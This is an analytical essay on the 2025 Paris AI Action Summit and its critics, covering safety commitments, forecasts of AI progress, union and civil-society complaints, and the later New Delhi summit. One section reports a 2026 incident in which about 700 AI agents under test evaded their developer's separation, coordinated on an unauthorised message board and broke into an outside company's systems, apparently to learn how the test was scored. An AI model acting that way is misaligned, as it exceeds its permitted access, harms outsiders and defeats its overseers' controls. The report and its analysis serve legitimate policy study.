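
Critics sometimes exaggerated what governments had committed to in Seoul. The governments had stated an "ambition" to develop proposals for consideration, which fell short of promising that leaders would agree on thresholds in February. But they could at least have reported their progress or set a new date.

Bouverot replied that there were "already quite a lot of commitments for AI companies". She wanted to make these compatible with one another and with regulation rather than ask for more. This was sensible, since a common scale of danger would have been more useful than more commitments. Each company had its own scale and its own names for the levels, so an outsider could not easily tell whether a "high" risk at one company would count as high at another.

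Her reply does not really answer the complaint, because the thresholds were a task for governments. The organisers also did little of the streamlining and did not follow up on the missing safety frameworks, including Mistral's. Wildeford was otherwise fairly positive about the voluntary commitments and noted that they covered every top company investing billions of dollars in AI. He thought they worked only if people shamed companies into keeping them, and nobody in Paris seemed to care about Mistral's missing framework.

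A milder defence came from Rebecca Finlay, head of the Partnership on AI, an American non-profit that brings together companies and civil-society groups. She told Axios (*"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit*) that the right conversations were happening because the right people were there, even if the official actions produced no tangible progress. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also called the discussions "really useful". They may well have been, but they did not give safety researchers the deadline they had come for.

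### How soon powerful AI would arrive

Amodei's statement, which Anthropic published as the summit ended, is the source of the phrase "missed opportunity" that many later critics repeated. He expected AI comparable to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning something like a new state full of highly intelligent people. It would arrive "possibly by 2026 or 2027" and "almost certainly no later than 2030". He wanted three subjects at the top of the next summit's agenda:

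1. Democratic societies should lead in AI, and authoritarian countries should not use it to establish global military dominance. Governments should pay more attention to the supply chain, including chips and the equipment for making them, and use AI judiciously to defend free societies.
2. International discussions should deal more fully with the security risks, from terrorists using AI to make weapons to the dangers of autonomous systems. Governments should enforce transparency about companies' safety plans and make it easier to measure dangerous abilities, including through outside evaluators.
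3. Governments should monitor AI's effects on the economy with their own, much greater resources, and eventually adopt policies to ensure that everyone shares in the benefits.

Some safety critics would have ranked the first demand lower or not made it at all. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought the most direct route to losing control was a race between the leading countries, and he praised both France and Britain for getting China and the United States into the same room. Wildeford was closer to Amodei and thought it essential that democracies control every part of AI. The first two demands can also conflict, because a China that cannot buy advanced chips has less reason to cooperate on testing. Anthropic also competes with Chinese developers, so it would gain commercially from policies that held them back.

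Hassabis, like Amodei, expected rapid progress. In January 2025 he had said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people at most intellectual work, was three to five years away. On a set of real software problems, the best model's score had risen from 2% at the start of 2024 to about 72% in December.

Sceptics saw the companies' forecasts as hype. Technology executives have often made bold forecasts when they needed investors, and all these companies were raising or spending enormous sums. Some politicians and executives also expected AI to follow the pattern of earlier technologies. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, told the summit that every generation worries that new technology will make the next generation's life worse, and that it is "almost always the opposite". The French Artificial Intelligence Commission had also treated gradual progress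 as the likely course, so the French government had some reason to think it had time.

Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that the money itself was evidence, since investors who knew the industry well were committing hundreds of billions of dollars. This is a weak argument, because investors have often been wrong together. His better argument was that people could doubt the executives' dates and still think it reckless to assume the executives would fail. The people who stood to gain from the forecasts were also the ones who had seen the newest models, so their interest was a reason to discount their claims but not to ignore them.

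Governments also have to start well before they know whether the forecasts are right if it takes three years to agree on thresholds and build the capacity to test for them. If the predicted systems arrived in 2030, governments would have had less time to spare than most of the leaders in Paris seemed to assume.

### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Some of the people who welcomed the French agenda were also worried about AI. Margaret Mitchell, the chief AI ethics scientist at Hugging Face, said that concern about existential risk had "drowned out" other concerns and gave policymakers little they could act on immediately. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute, who attended the Bletchley summit, called its focus on existential risk "really problematic". They were concerned about existing harms, such as biased algorithms and disinformation. In a speech in London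 on the opening day of the Bletchley summit, Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, described an elderly man who loses his health care because of a faulty algorithm, and asked whether that was not existential for him.

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, agreed that extinction was a distraction, but he counted the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons among the "real and urgent risks", together with cyberattacks and disinformation. He wanted public institutes to keep testing models for these risks, and to test for bias as well. He objected only to the idea of AI escaping human control, which he said policymakers had been too embarrassed to endorse and too afraid to dismiss. An article from eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on online trade, similarly listed the end of Bletchley's focus on risk among the summit's major achievements.

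MacCarthy wished the United States and Britain had signed the Paris statement, but his position is a poor defence of it. The signatories left out the use of AI for biological weapons and cyberattacks, as well as loss of control, and MacCarthy wanted much the same things on misuse as the safety researchers did.

Bengio said he embraced "completely" the French organisers' aim of bringing the benefits of AI to poorer countries, and denied that governments had to choose between that and preparing for extreme risks. Bouverot told AFP that she did not want to talk "only about the risks", and said in the earlier interview that nobody can solve everything.

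Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the dispute in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. Some participants read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated the dangers of AI.

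Those who had read the headlines about extinction rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by roughly a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently become less worried about immediate harms. In the first experiment, they rated AI as slightly more capable of causing those too. The second experiment gave the critics some support, because they rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result was just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The drop did not appear in the third and largest experiment. Every group rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

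The experiments make it hard to argue that alarming headlines stop ordinary people caring about bias or jobs. But Mitchell and Wachter were talking mainly about governments and conferences, where time and money are limited. A two-day summit that spends an afternoon on loss of control has less time for hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the study leaves open how institutions set agendas and distribute funding and expertise.

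*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) challenges one version of the claim, in which talk of extinction produces hype and investment that distract from real harms. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused the investment, which then led more people to worry about extinction. Even if talk of extinction did increase investment, attention to present harms would not necessarily have fallen.

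The Paris summit was a rough test of whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms, because the organisers took extinction off the main stage. If it had been crowding them out, present harms should have gained a lot of attention, but they gained only some. Bouverot opened with sustainability, jobs and public infrastructure, which pleased the AI researcher Kate Crawford, and the union leader Christy Hoffman warned from the stage that AI might displace many millions of workers within five years. But Ó hÉigeartaigh found the discussion of current harms "notably muted", and on energy and work the signatories mostly agreed to study the problem. Investment and national competition took up much of the summit. This suggests that governments' interest in growth drew more attention away from both causes than either cause drew from the other.

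### The forecasts against the evidence of 2026

Nearly two years later, some of these claims are easier to judge. The best-known measure of progress is METR's "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes about half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It was about an hour in March 2025, a month after the summit. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

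Even specialists had trouble predicting the pace of progress. In January 2026, when the best model had a horizon of about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, predicted about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within two months a new model had reached about 12, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecast much too conservative. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a plausible range from 5 to 66 hours, because METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough. November's figure is close to her original forecast, though it was measured on different tasks. In any case, sceptics who expected progress to stall soon after the summit were wrong.

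Those who doubted that test results would carry over to real work have a better case. METR also gave models tasks that require judgement. It asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) looked at the length of task that models complete 80% of the time, and compared estimates extrapolated from benchmarks with internal data from OpenAI and Google. He found that the estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's, and that the gap was growing. A company's daily work is full of unclear instructions and missing information, which test designers tend to remove.

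Evidence from inside Anthropic suggests the opposite. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company's models had improved about twice as fast over the past year as in the year before, and that AI itself was probably the main reason the faster pace had continued. Readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR also said that much of that evidence was open to several interpretations.

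Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what a doubling would imply. She had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted version. Her reasoning has three steps:

1. Progress comes from both more computing power and better methods. If the first grows at its old rate, the second has to speed up by more than a factor of two for the total to double. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. A total of four units then requires three from better methods. Cotra used a range of two to three times.
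2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the work speeds up, the work has to increase by the square of the desired gain, so by a factor of four to nine.
3. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so they need still more help to keep up the new pace. This brought her to a factor of about ten.

Anthropic's staff informally estimated a factor of 12. The agreement is interesting, but the result depends heavily on the assumption in the second step, and people often misjudge how much a tool has helped them. Cotra thought that if the acceleration compounded, a naive projection would reach superintelligence within a year. She presented this as an extrapolation, and Naam's figures are a reason to be careful with it.

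Amodei's forecast has therefore held up better than his critics expected, but it has not come true yet. By early December 2026 models could do some research tasks as well as skilled people but failed at others that a competent employee would manage, so they did not amount to the "country of geniuses" he described. He had called this only possible by 2026 or 2027, which leaves another year, and nearly certain by 2030. A forecast this loosely worded is hard to refute, but a government that had planned for it in 2025 would be better placed now than one that had planned for slow change.

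Bouverot's claim that there was no evidence of systems escaping control has held up less well. Back in Paris for a conference in February 2026, Russell spoke of "flashing warning signals" from the growing abilities and behaviour of AI systems, according to The Star's *AI triggering 'flashing warning signals', researcher says* (2026). A much clearer warning came that summer, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, Mitchell's employer, during a test.

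Two METR researchers and a contractor from Redwood Research investigated a hack by AI agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published in August, reports that the hack lasted several days and that the agents coordinated it on an unauthorised message board. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. About 700 of them took part and together achieved what none could have done alone, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). Their main motive seems to have been to find out how the test was scored.

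The agents got around the separation their developers had set up, acted together without permission and harmed an outside company, all in pursuit of a rather trivial goal. Bengio and Russell had warned about this kind of behaviour in 2025, when they could point only to invented scenarios. This was not loss of control in the full sense, because people were able to stop the agents and regain control, and there is no sign that the agents wanted power or had a plan against people. The incident does not prove that a catastrophe is likely, but it does mean that nobody can now say what Bouverot said in the interview less than two years ago.

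MacCarthy's distinction between real and far-fetched risks also looks weaker. He counted cyberattacks as real and escape from control as science fiction, but this incident involved a cyberattack by agents that had slipped out of control.

### What a better summit could have achieved

Any fair criticism of France has to consider what the United States would have accepted. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in The Times that the American delegation had ruled out any mention of existential risk. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, one of the angriest responses, therefore blamed the United States as well as France. But the French had kept the environment and the UN in the text despite American objections, and the United States did not sign. Adding a paragraph on catastrophic risk would have done them little further harm, and Britain, which wanted the statement to deal with national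 security, might have signed.

Several useful steps did not need American approval. France could have given Bengio's report a place on the main stage. It could have pressed Mistral to publish its framework before the summit and publicly asked the other late companies when they would publish theirs. Anderljung suggested persuading more Chinese companies to join the Seoul commitments, since Zhipu was the only Chinese company that had signed at first. He also proposed linking help for poorer countries to good safety practice, so that the French priorities and the older safety priorities would support each other. This condition could easily have been limited to countries that wanted to develop or host advanced systems, because it might have seemed unfair to those that build no frontier models.

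The interested governments could have published a first draft of thresholds without the United States. According to Wildeford, the companies' promises lacked clear levels at which AI becomes dangerous enough to need safeguards, the ability to notice when a model reaches them, and a plan for what to do next. A draft covering one or two dangers, such as help with biological weapons, would have been a reasonable goal after nine months of work. It would not have bound anyone, but national institutes could have tested models against it, and regulators could have borrowed from it.

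Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted to take safety out of the large summits. He thought that addressing extreme risks alongside diversity, jobs and economic growth at the next summit, in India, would produce weak results on all of them. A smaller process, limited to the most advanced models and run with security experts, would threaten American companies less than broad regulation would. It could start with dangers that both Washington and Beijing fear, such as criminals or terrorists using AI to attack power grids and banks. Vance's speech gives this some support, since he spoke of protecting American AI from theft and misuse.

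This plan seems the most realistic of the proposals, but governments that agree about hackers and terrorists may never get to the harder subject of loss of control, particularly if one of them refuses to discuss it. The plan would also exclude most of the countries that France had worked to bring in, though they would suffer from a catastrophe as much as anyone.

Others would go ahead without the United States. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence* reports that Maxime Fournes, who leads the campaign group, replied to members of the European Parliament by reminding them that other countries had built the Paris climate agreement despite years of American resistance, and that the EU's privacy law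 had changed how companies around the world handle data.

The privacy law worked because American companies wanted European customers, and the AI Act can put the same pressure on companies that sell models in Europe, but it is less effective against dangers that arise before a sale. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test run by their own developer. A European product rule would have done little to control that test, whereas the American government could have set conditions for it. So even an excellent summit in Paris could not have done much about the most advanced work in American laboratories while Washington refused to help. But it could have given other governments an agreed list of dangers, a date for the next step and some practice in working together before the warnings became harder to dismiss.

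## The charges of vagueness and industry influence, and the replies

Many of the summit's critics were glad that it had moved on from catastrophic risk. They wanted governments to talk about jobs, discrimination, the environment and the power of a few companies, and France had put most of these on the programme. They complained that the summit did very little about them.

In *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI called the Paris statement a "welcome shift" from talk of existential threats. But they thought the leading democracies had failed in their responsibility to find a common approach to regulation. They pointed out that JD Vance's speech against regulation contained some arguments for it. Vance said that large companies ask for safety rules to keep out competitors, which is a reason to enforce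 competition law. He also promised that AI would raise wages, which they thought would require strong labour protections and unions with a say in how employers use the technology. They doubted that the Trump administration would do either, but Vance's stated priorities overlapped with those of the Paris signatories.

AlgorithmWatch, a German and Swiss group that studies the effects of automated systems on people, had a similarly mixed view. In *AI Action Summit in Paris*, the group's directors, Müller and Spielkamp, welcomed Current AI and credited the summit with bringing the sustainability of AI into international politics, where they expected it to stay. But they found that many announcements shared the assumption that Europe needs more AI, bigger models and lighter rules, and need not worry much about energy because nuclear power is clean. They would have preferred systems targeted at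 particular problems.

### The unions' warning

Christy Hoffman, who leads UNI Global Union, an international federation of service workers' unions, told the summit that without worker representation AI could become "yet another engine of inequality" (Milmo). The European Trade Union Confederation, which represents 45 million workers, sent Macron an open letter on the opening day. It argued that any gains for workers would disappear if a handful of companies monopolised AI, according to *Major trade union group calls on Macron and AI Summit* (Davies, 2025). It asked governments to regulate AI in the workplace, give unions more places at future summits and enforce competition law, if necessary by breaking up the largest technology companies.

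French unions held a counter-summit in a theatre less than a kilometre from the Grand Palais. VOA's *On sidelines of AI Summit in Paris, unions denounce its harmful effects* (2025) quotes Sandrine Larizza, a union representative at the public employment service, as saying that generative AI was now answering emails from unemployed people in place of staff. The service had announced a partnership with Mistral a few days earlier. Marie Vairon, a postal workers' leader, said the post office was testing about 40 AI projects on its staff, and that a scheduling tool in general use since 2023 had produced inconclusive results.

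These accounts are one-sided and come from people who fear for their jobs, but they are much more specific than anything the governments wrote about work. The governments mostly agreed to study the subject.

### A statement that binds nobody

According to Davies in *'Devoid of any meaning'*, David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, said the statement did not "adequately speak to" real-world risks and harms. He thought "action" should also have meant repairing the harm AI had already done. He wanted more discussion of fair trade between large technology companies and smaller countries, and of access to computing power, which the abandoned "1% AI" plan was meant to provide.

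Jessica Galissaire of the French think tank Renaissance Numérique told Davies that texts agreed by so many countries often end in platitudes. She said that "sustainable" and "inclusive" mean nothing unless the signatories agree on their meaning, and that on fundamental rights the signatories had "just committed to talking more". She was more hopeful about the planned observatory on AI and energy, which later opened.

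The French had a good answer to part of this criticism. A summit without treaty powers can only ask for voluntary commitments, so the practical course was to assemble groups of countries and companies willing to go further than the rest. Justin Vaïsse, the director general of the Paris Peace Forum, helped start one in which the Forum and a partner organisation, everyone.ai, brought together governments, technology companies and child-development specialists to write guidelines for AI that children use (Paris Peace Forum, 2025). Such a group can start work at once, while a treaty takes years. Vaïsse did not regard it as a substitute for law, since he told GZERO Media at the summit that "we certainly have a right to regulate".

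A guest on a Carnegie Endowment podcast made a more ambitious defence of summits that produce only voluntary promises. He compared them with the eradication of smallpox, the reduction of nuclear weapons and the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, all of which looked messy while they were under way. But the Montreal Protocol is a binding treaty with trade restrictions, and the main cuts in nuclear weapons also came through treaties. A weak first step can lead to binding limits, as it did on ozone, but only because governments that had agreed a loose framework without limits went on to negotiate them in Montreal two years later.

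A voluntary text can also be specific. Access Now, an international digital-rights group, said the summit fell below a standard that governments had already accepted at the UN. Several General Assembly resolutions in the previous 18 months had opposed AI systems that are "impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law". Those resolutions are not binding either, but they identify something governments should not do. France could have asked the signatories to repeat that wording, or to set a date for reporting on their progress.

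Defenders sometimes read more into the statement than it contains. eTrade for all praised its wording that countries "must" control their own transition strategies, where diplomats would normally write "should". In the text published by the AI Action Summit, the word appears in an introductory clause about existing principles, and it protects governments' freedom to act as they choose, which is nearly the opposite of an obligation.

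Müller and Spielkamp applied the same objection to the Coalition for Sustainable AI. They refused to join because its founding document contained no enforceable obligations, and called such efforts "window-dressing". AlgorithmWatch joined a rival alliance of more than 100 civil-society groups. Müller and Spielkamp were right about the obligations, but "window-dressing" was too harsh, because the French coalition has done some useful work on measurement and public purchasing.

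The best evidence for the voluntary method comes from the next summit, in New Delhi. Clara Chappaz, by then France's ambassador for digital affairs and AI, said that 13 leading developers had committed there to publish data on how people use their systems and to test their models in underrepresented languages. In Fondation France-Asie's *Interview Nouveaux Regards with Clara Chappaz*, she concluded that "states acting together can influence private-sector actors". These promises are specific enough for outsiders to check, but so were the safety frameworks promised in Seoul, which several companies failed to publish on time. The Global Network Initiative found that governments in New Delhi had again set up no mechanism for tracking commitments.

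### The trade-fair complaint

Emrys Schoemaker of the advisory firm Caribou wrote that many observers saw the summit as "more of a trade fair for Paris's AI ambitions" than a serious attempt to govern the technology. In *Where Are All The People?*, Schoemaker named Current AI as one of the few bright spots. Davies described fancy corporate side events and a DJ who closed the first day at the Grand Palais. Axios wrote that the business day at Station F was more like a well-known start-up conference than like the earlier safety summits.

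Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, told the summit that "the biggest risk could be missing out," a line that critics remembered. Arthur Mensch of Mistral spoke shortly afterwards and urged Europeans to adopt AI faster. Both men sell the technology they were promoting. Even so, many governments already agreed with Pichai, which is partly why the French agenda attracted so many countries.

OpenAI executives told Axios that, in private meetings, government leaders were more interested in getting large data centres built than in discussing safety. OpenAI benefits from that impression, but it fits the view of Kak and Myers West, two delegates from the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry. They said that industry and the governments courting it were setting the real terms of the AI race in private, outside the summit. They said they "strongly support" the French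 plan for an open, public-interest alternative, but expected it to fail unless governments also dealt with a market "rigged in favour of a few tech giants".

The French could fairly reply that they misled nobody, since they were open about both the economic goal and the business day. eTrade for all adds that the largest companies had little reason to be pleased with the statement, since its signatories want to avoid market concentration. Mistral's success would also make the market slightly less concentrated, so promoting a French company was partly a way of resisting the American giants.

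That reply answers the charge of a hidden agenda but leaves the two aims in conflict. A government that wants investment from the largest companies cannot easily threaten them with competition law. France relied heavily on foreign money for its data centres, and Google was a core partner of Current AI. A year later, the AI Now Institute thought public-interest AI had been a fertile theme for the summit, but that the news coverage had left people remembering mostly Macron's praise of French champions.

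Macron, Vance and Ursula von der Leyen all complained in Paris about regulation or "red tape". Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute said in Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* that she often asks people to list the laws that stand in the way of progress, and that in many areas there are none. The AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, an obvious candidate, were not due to apply for another 18 months, so they could have held companies back only by making them worry about the rules in advance.

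Some critics doubted the idea of public-interest AI itself. Abeba Birhane, who runs the Artificial Intelligence Accountability Lab, argued that most such projects amount to "giving the 'public' more AI", or to better data for companies' existing models. Nyalleng Moorosi of the Distributed AI Research Institute was less sceptical but told Computer Weekly that a public project can still depend on a private cloud company under a contract that leaves unclear who owns the data. Current AI's first grants, which support auditing and local control of data, partly meet these objections.

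### Invitations and influence

Konstantinos Komaitis wrote in DFRLab's *At the AI Action Summit, bragging rights for hosts* (2025) that governments did not deal directly with other participants on the first day and met behind closed doors on the second. He said that civil-society groups had great difficulty getting tickets and that only governments contributed to the statement. Amnesty International (2025) called civil society's participation in the main programme "wholly inadequate" and criticised the organisers for not helping human-rights advocates who needed visas. TEDIC, a Paraguayan digital-rights group, quoted its Latin American counterpart Derechos Digitales, which observed that most representatives came from Europe and North America.

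Nobody seems to have published a count of the speakers in Paris, so it is hard to say how unbalanced the programme was. The EFF, an American digital-rights group, said before the summit that industry speakers "notably outnumber" those from civil society, but gave no figures. It also said the main programme had no panel on discrimination or sustainability. Hoffman was the only union leader on her panel on work, alongside the chief executives of Airbus and the staffing company Adecco and the head of the International Labour Organization, according to UNI Global Union's *UNI GS to AI Action Summit* (2025). The union federation called her one of the few people at the summit who spoke directly for workers.

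The most detailed count available, described by Gupta (2026) in *India's 'AI Impact Summit' Promises Little More Than Spectacle*, covers 793 public events at the New Delhi summit. Government bodies helped to organise about 40% of them, and companies and industry associations about 35%, which left roughly 200 for everyone else. These figures are only a rough guide to what a count in Paris would have found, because they cover organisers rather than speakers and because the New Delhi summit, unlike the one in Paris, was open to the public. Industry is also prominent at other AI conferences. Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, report that almost half the speakers at a recent UN-run summit in Geneva came from technology companies.

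The number of countries is easier to compare, and here the French have a strong case. Velasco and colleagues count the same 28 participants at Bletchley and Seoul. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists only 20 governments, with Rwanda the only African one. People from more than 100 countries came to Paris, and South Africa, Senegal and Morocco were among the new signatories. India, a guest at Bletchley, co-chaired the Paris summit. Linda Griffin of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, told Computer Weekly that the French "did a good job of broadening the tent". The organisers had also consulted hundreds of organisations and several thousand members of the public.

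Faisal Lalani of the Global Center on AI Governance, one of three experts interviewed for New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit* (2025), agreed that the organisers had brought poorer countries "to the table". To give these countries more influence, he suggested that future summit declarations should address their particular problems and include more commitments that they had initiated themselves. In the long run, he said, they should have proportional representation in global institutions. The Paris statement does badly at addressing their particular problems, since it treats developing countries as one group in need of help.

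The organisers changed almost nothing after experts criticised the leaked draft, which also supports Komaitis. Participants probably had more influence over the projects, especially Current AI and the work on sustainability, which took shape over months of meetings. The Global Network Initiative describes the impact of the Paris steering committee and working groups as "variable".

Workers' representatives got at least one thing they wanted in Paris, where more than 70 employers signed a pledge that included collective bargaining, consultation with unions, training and better conditions for people in the AI supply chain. In UNI Global Union's *Trustworthy AI pledge shows employer support for collective bargaining* (2025), Hoffman praised the signatories but said the pledge was "not a replacement for regulation". According to UNI Global Union's *We're the unseen force behind AI*, the supply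 chain includes people who label data or moderate disturbing material for eight to ten hours a day, and a group of African workers who do these jobs came to the summit to ask for living wages and union representation. It is unclear whether the pledge has improved their pay.

Rebecca Finlay's defence of the summit, that the right people were there, is also a reply to this charge. She told Axios that the conversations had to include industry, civil society and universities as well as policymakers. Some conversations of that kind took place in Paris, but mostly at side events. Griffin thought that people there spoke more freely, and more angrily, about the power of a few companies than at any other big AI gathering she knew of, but most of the leaders who could have acted on their complaints were elsewhere.

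An article published by Data Privacy Brasil before the summit said the public consultation had shown the value of involving civil society, but warned that governments usually listen only after they have made their decisions, in a "tick-the-box manner". The problem continued at the later summit in New Delhi, where the organisers did not admit civil society on the day that Modi spoke to heads of state and company executives.

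### Bouverot's account a year later

Bouverot looked back on the Paris summit in a speech in New Delhi on 20 February 2026. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale* (2026), she said that Stargate and DeepSeek had exposed fierce competition over AI, which gave other countries a reason to work together. She named France, India, Brazil, Japan, Germany and Canada as members of "coalitions of the willing" that wanted inclusive, sustainable AI and more sovereignty. She also said that AI was "not the preserve of a few companies".

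Her examples were more practical than anything in the Paris statement. She had seen an Indian smartphone app that checks a person's cough for early signs of tuberculosis. French and Indian organisations had agreed to share health data while protecting patients' privacy. She also mentioned Current AI's translation device and a competition for AI that uses less energy, both of which grew out of projects launched in Paris.

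This is a reasonable defence of the coalition method, though most of her examples involved only France and India, which might have cooperated on health without the Paris summit. She did not say how any large AI company had changed its behaviour because of the summit. A coalition of the willing can build what its members want, but it can do little about a company or government that stays out. The United States did sign the New Delhi declaration, along with China and more than 90 countries in all, but the Global Network Initiative says the declaration does not address human rights.

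On children, Bouverot said, "We must demand and strengthen age verification mechanisms." Chappaz also spoke of regulating the systems that recommend content to teenagers. French officials therefore seem to agree with the critics that voluntary action is not enough when a harm is serious and voters care about it.

### Agreement and disagreement with the safety researchers

Both groups of critics wanted enforceable duties and a way to check whether companies and governments had kept their earlier promises. Max Tegmark complained to Davies about "appeasing words that lack substance", a complaint that a human-rights group might also have made. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, who worries about human extinction, had said before the summit that France seemed to want "a French industry fair".

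The critics would not necessarily enforce the same things. Many safety researchers valued the Seoul commitments and were angry that France did not follow them up. The AI Now Institute thought that such commitments could create an "illusion of progress", and that they covered a narrow set of future risks while neglecting labour, competition and children's safety. Tasioulas and colleagues went further and wanted governments to stop framing regulation mainly as AI safety. Yoshua Bengio, by contrast, thought the possible scale of a catastrophe was a reason to act before scientists agreed about it.

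The groups also differ over open models. Griffin considered it a great success that the Paris summit changed a discussion in which open-source AI had figured only as a risk. Safety researchers who fear misuse have reason to regret that change for the most capable models, but much less reason to object to the small, specialised models that Moorosi recommended.

Testing offers more room for agreement. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, wanted countries to build shared infrastructure for testing AI, with common standards like those for aircraft and medicines. A public body with the power to inspect a model before release could check whether it helps people make biological weapons and whether it shows some kinds of bias. The body could not find every harm, since a hiring system may be unfair because of how an employer uses it, but neither group would lose anything from its work.

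They disagree most about the form of future summits. In July 2026, Velasco and colleagues still argued for their two tracks, a small group on the most advanced AI and a more open forum. The Global Network Initiative wants "mingled tracks", where officials, companies and civil society deliberate together. A small group would probably reach agreement faster, but unions and human-rights groups would be limited to the open forum and have no say in decisions about the most powerful systems. Giving them a few seats in the smaller group would partly answer that objection, though governments might then be less willing to discuss security secrets there.
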